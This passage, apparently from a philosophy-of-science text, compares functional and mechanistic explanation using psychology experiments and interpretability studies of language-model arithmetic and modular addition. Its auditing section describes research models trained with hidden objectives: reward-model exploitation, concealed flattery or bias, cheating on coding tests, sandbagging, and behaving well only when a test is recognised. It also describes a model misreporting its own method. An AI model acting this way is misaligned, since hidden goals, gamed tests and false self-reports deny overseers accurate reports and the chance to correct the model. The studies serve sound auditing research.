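The times in the table rule out successive addition for the faster machine, but they don't prove that it uses partial products. It might instead multiply by repeated doubling. To multiply by 31, it would double the number four times and then do four additions to combine the results. To multiply by 32, it would only have to double the number five times, so it would be faster at 32 than at 31. A machine using partial products would take equally long for both. Comparing the two times would test for doubling, but an experimenter who hadn't thought of doubling might never make the comparison, so side effects such as timing help us choose only among the analyses that somebody has proposed.

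### Working memory and mimicry

Barrett's example is the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. Hitch et al. (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, recall that the model came from behavioural experiments. People could hold a short list in mind with little or no interference if it was much shorter than the longest list they could remember. Baddeley and Hitch inferred that short-term storage is only one part of a larger system, and that another part, the "central executive", controls attention.

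In the model's phonological loop, speech sounds fade unless rehearsal refreshes them. Long words take longer to rehearse than short ones, so more of them should fade before people can rehearse them again, and people do remember fewer long words. If rehearsal is the reason, the difference should disappear when people can't rehearse, and it does when they have to keep repeating a word such as "the" while they memorise the list. Anyone who thinks long words are harder for some other reason has to explain why repeating "the" removes the difference.

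Behavioural evidence isn't always this clear. When proponents of three rival models of working memory jointly tested the models, using letter sequences and a second task, each model predicted some of the results, but none predicted them all.

Cummins himself raises a more general objection. A third machine might multiply without using successive addition, but calculate how long successive addition would take and wait that long before answering. From its answers and response times, experimenters would infer the wrong algorithm. Cummins thinks they could still detect this. They might find a way to disable the timing without disabling the multiplication, or the timing might go wrong for very large numbers. Barrett also makes the first point, and adds that we should prefer a simpler analysis to one with a hidden timer.

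Psychologists have had a dispute of this kind. When people judge whether two pictured objects have the same shape, they take longer the further they would have to turn one object to line it up with the other. Some psychologists explain this by saying that people mentally rotate something like a picture, which takes longer for larger angles. Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that people may instead be using what they know about how long real objects take to turn. Cummins notes that the times would then be something people work out rather than a side effect of the process. One test is whether the times change with people's beliefs. If people took longer after hearing that the object was heavy, for instance, their knowledge of objects would be affecting the times.

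Barrett's appeal to simplicity works well against the machine with a timer, because the timer does nothing except mislead us. Pylyshyn's proposal is less vulnerable to it, because people know how objects move and could use that knowledge without any special device.

### Serial and parallel comparison

Simplicity doesn't settle one of the best-known cases. Sternberg found that people took about 38 milliseconds longer to respond for each extra digit in a memorised list, and inferred that they compare the digits with the test digit one after another. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed mathematically that a parallel process, which makes all the comparisons at once, can produce the same times.

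Suppose the comparisons run in parallel and share a fixed amount of processing capacity, and when one finishes, the others divide up its share. Suppose also that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, but four are running, so one finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining three then run at a third of full speed, and the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average. All four take 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds on average, the same as four comparisons made one after another at full speed. The whole spread of times is also the same, so more trials of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two algorithms.

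Psychologists can separate some parallel processes from serial ones with better experiments. Suppose there are two digits, each comparison takes 100 milliseconds, and we can slow either comparison by 30 milliseconds. If people make the comparisons in turn, slowing both adds 60 milliseconds. If they make both at once, each with its own capacity, slowing both adds only 30, because the delays overlap. But this test fails when the comparisons share their capacity as described above. The total work then takes the same time in either arrangement, so slowing both adds 60 again.

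Piccinini and Craver have a good point here. A neuroscientist who could record from the cells that make the comparisons might see whether the comparisons overlap in time, and settle a question that response times leave open. But this uncertainty affects only part of Sternberg's analysis. His explanation of the equal slopes for "yes" and "no" still holds, because people who make the comparisons in parallel but finish them all before answering would also show equal slopes.

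### How a language model adds

Response times are little use for finding out how an ordinary language model adds numbers, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, whichever numbers they are. Researchers who don't look inside the model have to rely on other behaviour, such as its mistakes or its own description of its method.

Anthropic's 2025 study of attribution graphs showed that a model's description of its own method can be misleading. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model combined the estimate with the last digit, 5, to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying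 the 1, and then adding the tens.

A functional analysis based on this description would have been wrong, as the researchers discovered by looking inside the model. But psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about their own mental processes, which is one reason they measure side effects. The model's mistakes could also provide evidence. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95, while a system that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size could answer 85 or 105. A model whose answers were often ten too high would therefore be unlikely to be using the school method with an occasional forgotten carry. We could collect such mistakes without looking inside, though few people would have thought to test for the two-path method.

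*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, describes a method that is even less like the one taught in school. They found the units that matter most for arithmetic in several language models and sorted them by the patterns they respond to. Many of these units behave like narrow rules. One responds when the answer lies between 4 and 6, and makes answers such as "5" and "005" more likely. Rules can combine to produce an answer. If one favours numbers from 90 to 99 and another favours numbers ending in 5, then 95 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

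By Cummins's standards, a functional analysis with little organisation explains little, and rules that apply in no particular order have hardly any organisation. A list of such rules may still be the correct functional analysis of how these models add, but it is less satisfying than a flow chart with a few steps. It is also risky to infer a general method from a long run of correct answers, because a model with enough overlapping rules may do well on the sums that people usually test and fail on others.

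### Predicting which answers are wrong

Researchers who know which algorithm a model uses and where its variables are should be able to predict when the model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their five tasks included judging whether an item's price lies between two limits, completing sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, recalling facts and answering exam questions.

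They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typing errors, translating them or swapping the dollar sign for a different currency's. The model did worse. On the sentences about two people, for example, its accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when the researchers rephrased them. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting which answers would be correct:

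- **Confidence:** how probable the model makes the words of its own answer.
- **A probe:** a simple classifier that learns to tell correct answers from wrong ones by looking at activations, with no account of the algorithm.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** a test of whether the model has computed the algorithm's variables in its usual way.

Counterfactual simulation uses the rotation method described earlier to find where the model stores a variable. The researchers then make interchange interventions, in which they take the variable's value from a run on a new question and insert it into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If most of these runs then give the answer that the algorithm would give, the researchers predict that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

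Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of the versions tested.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
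| Sentences about two people, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed tasks. Its advantage was smaller on questions like those the researchers had used to find the variables. On ordinary exam questions, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. Huang and colleagues think this is because the exam covers subjects as different as law and algebra, whose questions share only a multiple-choice format, so researchers know very little about the algorithm.

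The probes also had access to the model's activations, but they did worse than confidence on the translated sentences. On the rephrased ones, the probe on the last word scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Access to activations was most useful when the researchers already knew from a functional analysis what to look for. This fits Piccinini and Craver's claim, which Fodor also accepted, that knowledge of function and knowledge of mechanism belong together.

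The experiment is a weaker test of behavioural evidence, because Huang and colleagues compared their method with only one measure that doesn't look inside the model, which was confidence. They didn't, for instance, test asking each question in several ways and checking whether the answers agree.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games compare the two kinds of evidence more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model would, for example, add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because documents in its training data claimed that reward models give such recipes high scores. Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access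 to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts.

This result seems to favour looking inside the model, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so we can't credit their success to the weights alone. One game with four teams is also a small sample.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a repeatable comparison of auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

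With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. With the best tool, which also relied only on the models' behaviour, it succeeded in 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, the audited model continued them, and the auditor received the results. When the auditor had to write the beginnings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of its attempts it didn't try to write any. How well behavioural evidence works therefore depends a great deal on how it is collected.

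Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted some of the behaviours by training models on documents describing them. When these models had weaker training against revealing the behaviour, the auditor's average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation to 46.9% with the activation tools. For models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. When the training against revealing the behaviour was stronger, the auditor did slightly worse with the activation tools than without them.

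The averages hide some large differences. In one version of the model that expressed doubts about laws regulating AI, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to AI policy. With the helper model's varied prompts, it found the behaviour 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped to find this, but the auditor nearly always found it by having the model write the user's messages, because the model often wrote as a user who worked at Anthropic.

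Even accurate information about a model's internals was not always enough for the auditor to work out what the model was doing. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating.

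These results may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which would make interpretability methods look better than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that how researchers train such test models affects how well these methods recover the planted behaviour.

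Outside tests may also tend to miss some behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025 in which prompting alone wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on ability tests. Such a model is a practical version of Cummins's machine with a timer, since it has been trained to behave like a less capable system. Barrett's appeal to simplicity is a poor guide when somebody may have trained the system to mislead us.

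### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had trained into the models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that included a function called "randomNum(max, min)". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. An AI agent edited the prompt in various ways and had Gemma answer each version 30 times. Gemma made the mistake 26 times with the original prompt, but only once after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

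The researchers then tested whether access to the model's activations helps predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading the activations, including sparse autoencoders and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

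Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools did better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor has already read. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output stated the causal relation in only 0.6% of cases. Barez and colleagues list making such tools useful to automated auditors as an open challenge.

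The experiment also weakens the argument that researchers need to look inside a model to come up with hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool for doing this had suggested why a model behaved as it did. In one, a model ignored a faulty calculator and gave the right answer because it had already worked it out itself. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. But guessing the cause is easier than knowing which guess is right, and the two-path method of addition may be harder to guess.

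The results don't show that behaviour can reveal a model's algorithm, because the study's explanations concern which changes to a prompt would change the answer. Gemma might have recognised a familiar kind of function and repeated what such functions normally do, or it might have worked out the correct range and then let the names override it. The effect of editing the names fits both accounts. Further edits might distinguish them, as the choice of 31 and 32 would distinguish two ways of multiplying, but the experiments so far identify what triggers the mistake, not the steps that lead to it.

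Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the predictor change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but not against the interventions that Huang and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only behaviours whose causes a change to the prompt could reveal. Such a change is much harder to find when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, since a prompt that looks less like a test usually differs in other ways too. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations.

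## One function, several algorithms: networks that learn modular addition

Researchers have traced one small behaviour, modular addition, to a network's weights. To add modulo 113, we add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 5 + 7 = 12 but 100 + 30 = 17. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. We describe such a network's behaviour by saying that it returns a + b mod 113. Several groups have looked for the algorithm behind this behaviour, so we can see what happened to a functional analysis once researchers filled in the details.

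### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly while failing on the rest, and it began to get unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late success "grokking". From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm:

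1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn. The network stores the angle's cosine and sine, which give a point on a circle.
2. Combine the stored values into the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113. Do this for a few frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

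The right answer always scores 1. Adding 113 to a number changes its angle by a whole number of full turns, so the network never has to subtract 113.

Suppose a = 5 and b = 7. At frequency 1, the right answer, 12, scores cos 0 = 1, but 13 scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998, so a tiny error in the calculation could put 13 ahead. Frequency 14 separates these two answers well, since 13 scores only 0.712, but other numbers then score almost as high as 12. Moving eight numbers along turns the angle by 14 × 8/113 = 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle, so 20 scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives some pair of answers nearly equal scores in this way.

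The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows their scores for a = 5 and b = 7 with each frequency weighted equally, though the trained network gave them slightly different weights.

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
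| 28 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The five waves all peak at the right answer, 12, and largely cancel elsewhere. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 28 and 109, tie at only about half the score of 12.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its error rose. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, its error fell by 70%, so the rest had been adding to the error. When they removed the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas of sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3% and changed no answers.

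The account also explained the grokking. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but its calculation steadily came to rely more on the five frequencies. Performance jumped only afterwards, as the training program's penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers. Someone who saw only the network's answers would have thought it learned to add during the jump, but it had already learned most of the method by then.

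### A second way to get the same answers

Step 2 multiplies values that come from the two inputs. A transformer can do this with its attention heads, because the amount of information a head takes from each input depends on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, removed this ability by fixing the attention so that it always took the same amount from both inputs. The networks with fixed attention also learned to answer every pair correctly, but by a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. They called the one that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock algorithm.

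A network that uses the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 3 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 5 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre towards 3. The pair 8 and 10 adds up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and its midpoint lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which the network's units can easily produce, rather than products.

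The weakness is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart. The score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap. Here are the scores of the correct answer, 6, for one frequency on a clock face:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
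| 12 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

If the numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and contains no information about the answer. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the same midpoint, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

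Zhong and colleagues found the difference inside the network by measuring how the scores would change if they slightly moved the point for a, and comparing this with moving the point for b. The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the points, so moving either one should have the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity of the two effects was 99.37% in a typical Pizza network and 33.36% in a typical Clock network.

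Both networks always answer correctly, but they differ in how much the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the two numbers being added. On a scale from 0, where the gap determines the score, to 1, where the gap is irrelevant, the Pizza network got 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The answers' scores are a side effect of the method, like the response times of Cummins's multiplying machines. Someone who could see these scores could therefore tell the two networks apart without looking inside, if they thought to sort the scores by gap.

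Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by reducing the networks to one or a few circles. With only one frequency's circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly and failed completely at particular gaps between the two inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how far attention could depend on the inputs. As they allowed more dependence, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to use Clock at some frequencies and Pizza at others. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and deeper ones did so less often. Some networks laid out the numbers along a line, and the researchers didn't work out how these networks added. So the familiar description covered only some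 of the networks that training produced, even for such a simple task.

### Filling in the middle layer

Nanda and colleagues knew all their network's weights but didn't explain how its middle layer turned the values it received into the ones the last step needed. For Pizza networks, Zhong and colleagues had established what the layer does, but only by running every input through it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer does it.

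The layer receives a point whose angle is half the sum of the two inputs' angles, and it has to double this angle. Yip and colleagues found that each unit responds to the half-sum angle shifted by its own offset, φ, and passes on a wave shifted by twice that offset. The offsets of the different units are spread almost evenly round the circle. Adding up the units' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is:

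∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, k is the frequency expressed as an angle, and the integral runs over a full circle of offsets. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs, apart from the factor for the gap. This account let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error from its weights alone, without trying every pair. It also explained why the scores of Pizza networks depend on the gap less than the formula implies. The networks also use frequencies twice as large as the main ones, which help when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

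He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, did similar work for networks with one middle layer and no attention. They said earlier researchers hadn't fully explained how units that each respond to one frequency produce a correct answer together. Each unit alone gives a noisy, biased signal. They proved that the noise cancels, as in a majority vote, if the units at each frequency have suitably balanced offsets. They also explained that the frequency that comes to dominate a unit during training is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one middle unit need not settle on a single frequency.

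### One description for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) looked instead for what the different networks have in common. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that Clock and Pizza carry out the same strategy in different ways, just as two programs may both search a road network by visiting the nearest places first but store their lists of places differently.

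The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 66 leaves 0 when divided by 6 and 1 when divided by 11, it must be 12. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only one fits both. A prime such as 113 can't be factored as 66 can, but frequencies can narrow the candidates in a similar way. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves 12, 20 and 28 as strong candidates. Frequency 35 then counts heavily against 20, and frequency 52 counts against 28. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that lie close together at some frequency an "approximate coset", and the whole strategy the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

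They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention closely followed a logarithmic curve. They also replaced the activity of first-layer units with simple waves in networks of up to four layers, across many training settings, and the networks usually kept their accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they needed a more complicated formula.

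The description is general partly because its central term is loosely defined. McCracken and colleagues say that any unit whose activity follows a wave fits their definition of an approximate coset, so the claim that networks use approximate cosets adds little to the claim that their units follow waves. The logarithmic growth is a more informative prediction, because it could have turned out false. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It used simple classifiers to predict from a network's activations whether a number belonged to a natural subset, such as the even numbers. The classifiers did better on natural subsets than on random ones, but their success varied a lot between runs and was sometimes close to guessing even when the network itself was very accurate.

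Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that trained networks use the Clock algorithm at all. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and studied the units that shared a frequency as a group. In networks with ordinary attention, which were supposed to be Clocks, the combined inputs to these units formed the same filled disc of midpoints as in Pizza networks. So did those in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two points side by side, without adding them, were noticeably different. They kept all four coordinates, which produce the Pizza disc when added in pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four designs carry out the same mapping from two circles to one, with different intermediate steps.

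Their own measurements show that Clock and Pizza networks are similar but not identical. One measure compares where two groups of networks place their units' strongest responses. Clock and Pizza networks differed by only 0.03 on it, while each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from the networks that kept the points separate. But on the measure of whether moving either point has the same effect, the gap between Clock and Pizza networks was large (0.78), though some individual networks could not be told apart. Attention seems to do some of the multiplying in Clock networks, but less than Zhong and colleagues thought, with the units doing the rest.

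The general idea also applies to other tasks and networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports units that each have a single frequency in networks that add pairs of remainders, such as one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, an image-generating network, that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

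Researchers had found a mixture of all frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, so these networks seemed to use a less intelligible method than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which gives each number from 1 to 6 a position, counting from 0. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their positions, 3 and 4, and subtract 6 because the list repeats after six numbers. This gives position 1, which holds 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, only a few clear frequencies remain, and the networks turn out to multiply by adding positions. Researchers already had all the weights, but could not make sense of them until they had the right functional description.

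### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without describing it. They first make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter to its performance on the task, so the variants should still follow the same algorithm. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, as it should when both models follow the same algorithm, and 0 if it always happens.

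Sun and Toneva calibrated their test on a task where they knew the algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two use counting to detect duplicates. Each solution had 100 variants, all more than 96% accurate. Variants of the same solution scored high against each other. Different sorting solutions scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting solutions scored 0.01 against counting solutions. The test can therefore detect when two solutions share a broad approach but differ in detail, as McCracken and colleagues say Clock and Pizza do. Sun and Toneva did not run it on networks that do modular addition.

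They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier researchers had found that models within each family handle such sentences the same way, but that the two families differ. Sun and Toneva found average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. They couldn't explain why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. Their test also depended on earlier work on mechanisms, because they needed to know which parts of each model were involved in the task before they could change the others.

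They argue that we can't usefully ask whether two models have the same algorithm without choosing a level of abstraction. A network described unit by unit shares its algorithm with almost no other network, while one described only by its answers shares its algorithm with every network that gives the same answers. For modular addition, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treated rotations as the algorithm and sines and cosines as a way of implementing them. McCracken and colleagues treat the rotations as implementation too.

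### A completed sketch or a better functional description

Piccinini and Craver could cite this history in support of their view. The original account left one step unexplained, and later researchers filled it in by showing what individual units contribute and how their offsets fit together. They also corrected the account, because networks with ordinary attention now seem to do less of the multiplying in attention than the Clock algorithm requires. Nobody could have learned this from the networks' answers, and the scores alone had made the algorithms look more distinct than they are.

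But the explanations that filled the gap were largely functional too. Yip and colleagues explained the middle layer by describing each unit as contributing one rectangle to an estimate of an area, and He and colleagues explained the middle layer of their networks as a vote. Both accounts describe jobs, and they explain the layer because many different sets of weights could do those jobs. Yip and colleagues found the pattern in another 150 transformers. Their work is still mechanistic, since they also identified which units do each job, but learning the structure mattered because it led to a better account of the functions.

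Fodor's argument about special sciences seems to apply to the more abstract description. If we replaced it with a list of every network's weights joined by "or", we would lose the generalisation that all the networks narrow down the answer with a few frequencies. How well his argument applies depends on how different the networks are. If Clock and Pizza are distinct mechanisms that carry out one strategy, as McCracken and colleagues said at first, they are a good example of multiple realisation. If both kinds of network do nearly the same thing internally, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now say, then one mechanism may correspond to the function, and a reductivist could accept the generalisation.

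Both results leave the functional description dependent on evidence about mechanisms, because researchers found the shared strategy by examining the insides of hundreds of networks. The most abstract description also doesn't replace the others. It explains why a network needs several frequencies, but not why a Pizza network with only one frequency fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. To explain that failure, we need to know that the network works with midpoints.

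The formula that Nanda and colleagues gave for the scores has lasted better than their account of the steps before it. It accounted for 95% of the variation in their network's scores, and later work has kept it, with an extra factor for the gap in Pizza networks. In 2023 the formula already explained why the network gets pairs right that it has never seen, but it was only a sketch of how the network combines the two angles.

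## Does the task explain something the mechanism does not?

Circles and frequencies explain how a network adds modulo 113, but not why. A similar network would have learned to multiply if researchers had trained it on products. Some philosophers and psychologists think that the problem a system solves is part of the explanation of its behaviour, and that no description of its parts can replace that problem in the explanation.

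### Why a cash register adds

The idea goes back to the highest of Marr's three levels, the description of the problem. Marr (1982) held that at this level we should ask both what a device does and why. His example is a supermarket cash register. What it does is add, and the reason lies in what we expect of shopping:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying just the something.
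2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the bill.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr calls it a mathematical theorem that these rules define addition. That isn't quite right if the third rule is, as he reads it, the law that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four rules, yet it would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. To exclude it, we must also assume that a shopper's payments for two separate piles add up in the ordinary way. Marr's main point still holds, because the reasons for adding come from shopping and are the same for mechanical and electronic registers. He compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through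 feathers alone, since we need some aerodynamics to make sense of a feather's shape.

"Why does the register add?" can also be a question about causes. This register adds because its designers knew what shops need. Such explanations are common in biology, as when we say a fawn has spots to hide it from predators. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* reports experiments in which adults accepted such an explanation only if they thought the function had helped cause the feature. Piccinini and Craver can accept these explanations, because they never claimed that explanations by earlier causes are mechanism sketches. To challenge them, a defender of Marr has to show that the task helps explain the capacity itself.

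### Explaining a capacity by a mathematical function

The philosopher Frances Egan tries to show that the task does explain something the mechanism does not. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, she discusses explanations that name a mathematical function the system computes and then show how computing it, in the system's normal surroundings, amounts to exercising the capacity being explained.

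One of her examples is our ability to keep our eyes still. People can hold their gaze for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep a record of where the eyes are pointing. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives signals about the eyes' velocity and turns them into a lasting record of position. The network therefore integrates, meaning that it adds up velocity over time. If the eyes move right at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds and then left at 100 degrees per second for 0.04 seconds, they end up 10 − 4 = 6 degrees to the right of where they started.

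Egan thinks this explains something even before we know how the neurons do it. Mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to brains, so once we know that a network integrates, we can predict its output for movements that nobody has tested. The function also gives us a standard for what counts as a mistake. If someone's hand overshoots a cup because the brain miscalculated the distance, the miscalculation explains the failure. Egan argues that a purely physical description of the neurons would include the same events but give us no grounds for calling any of them a miscalculation.

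She also uses the example against Kaplan, who requires the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to components of the mechanism or their activities. In Seung's network, the state of the whole network represents eye position, and no individual cell or group of cells does. This is a problem for a strict reading of Kaplan's rule, but less of one for Piccinini and Craver, who allow configurations of components to carry out a function.

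Egan is willing to call such explanations mechanism sketches, as their critics do, since they don't fully specify how the mechanism works. But she holds that they explain because they identify the function, not because an account of the parts is expected to follow. She also insists that a full explanation of cognition must include the neural mechanisms. Her view is therefore close to Weiskopf's later one, that an explanation can be genuine even though others remain to be found.

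### What needs explaining, and why the system succeeds

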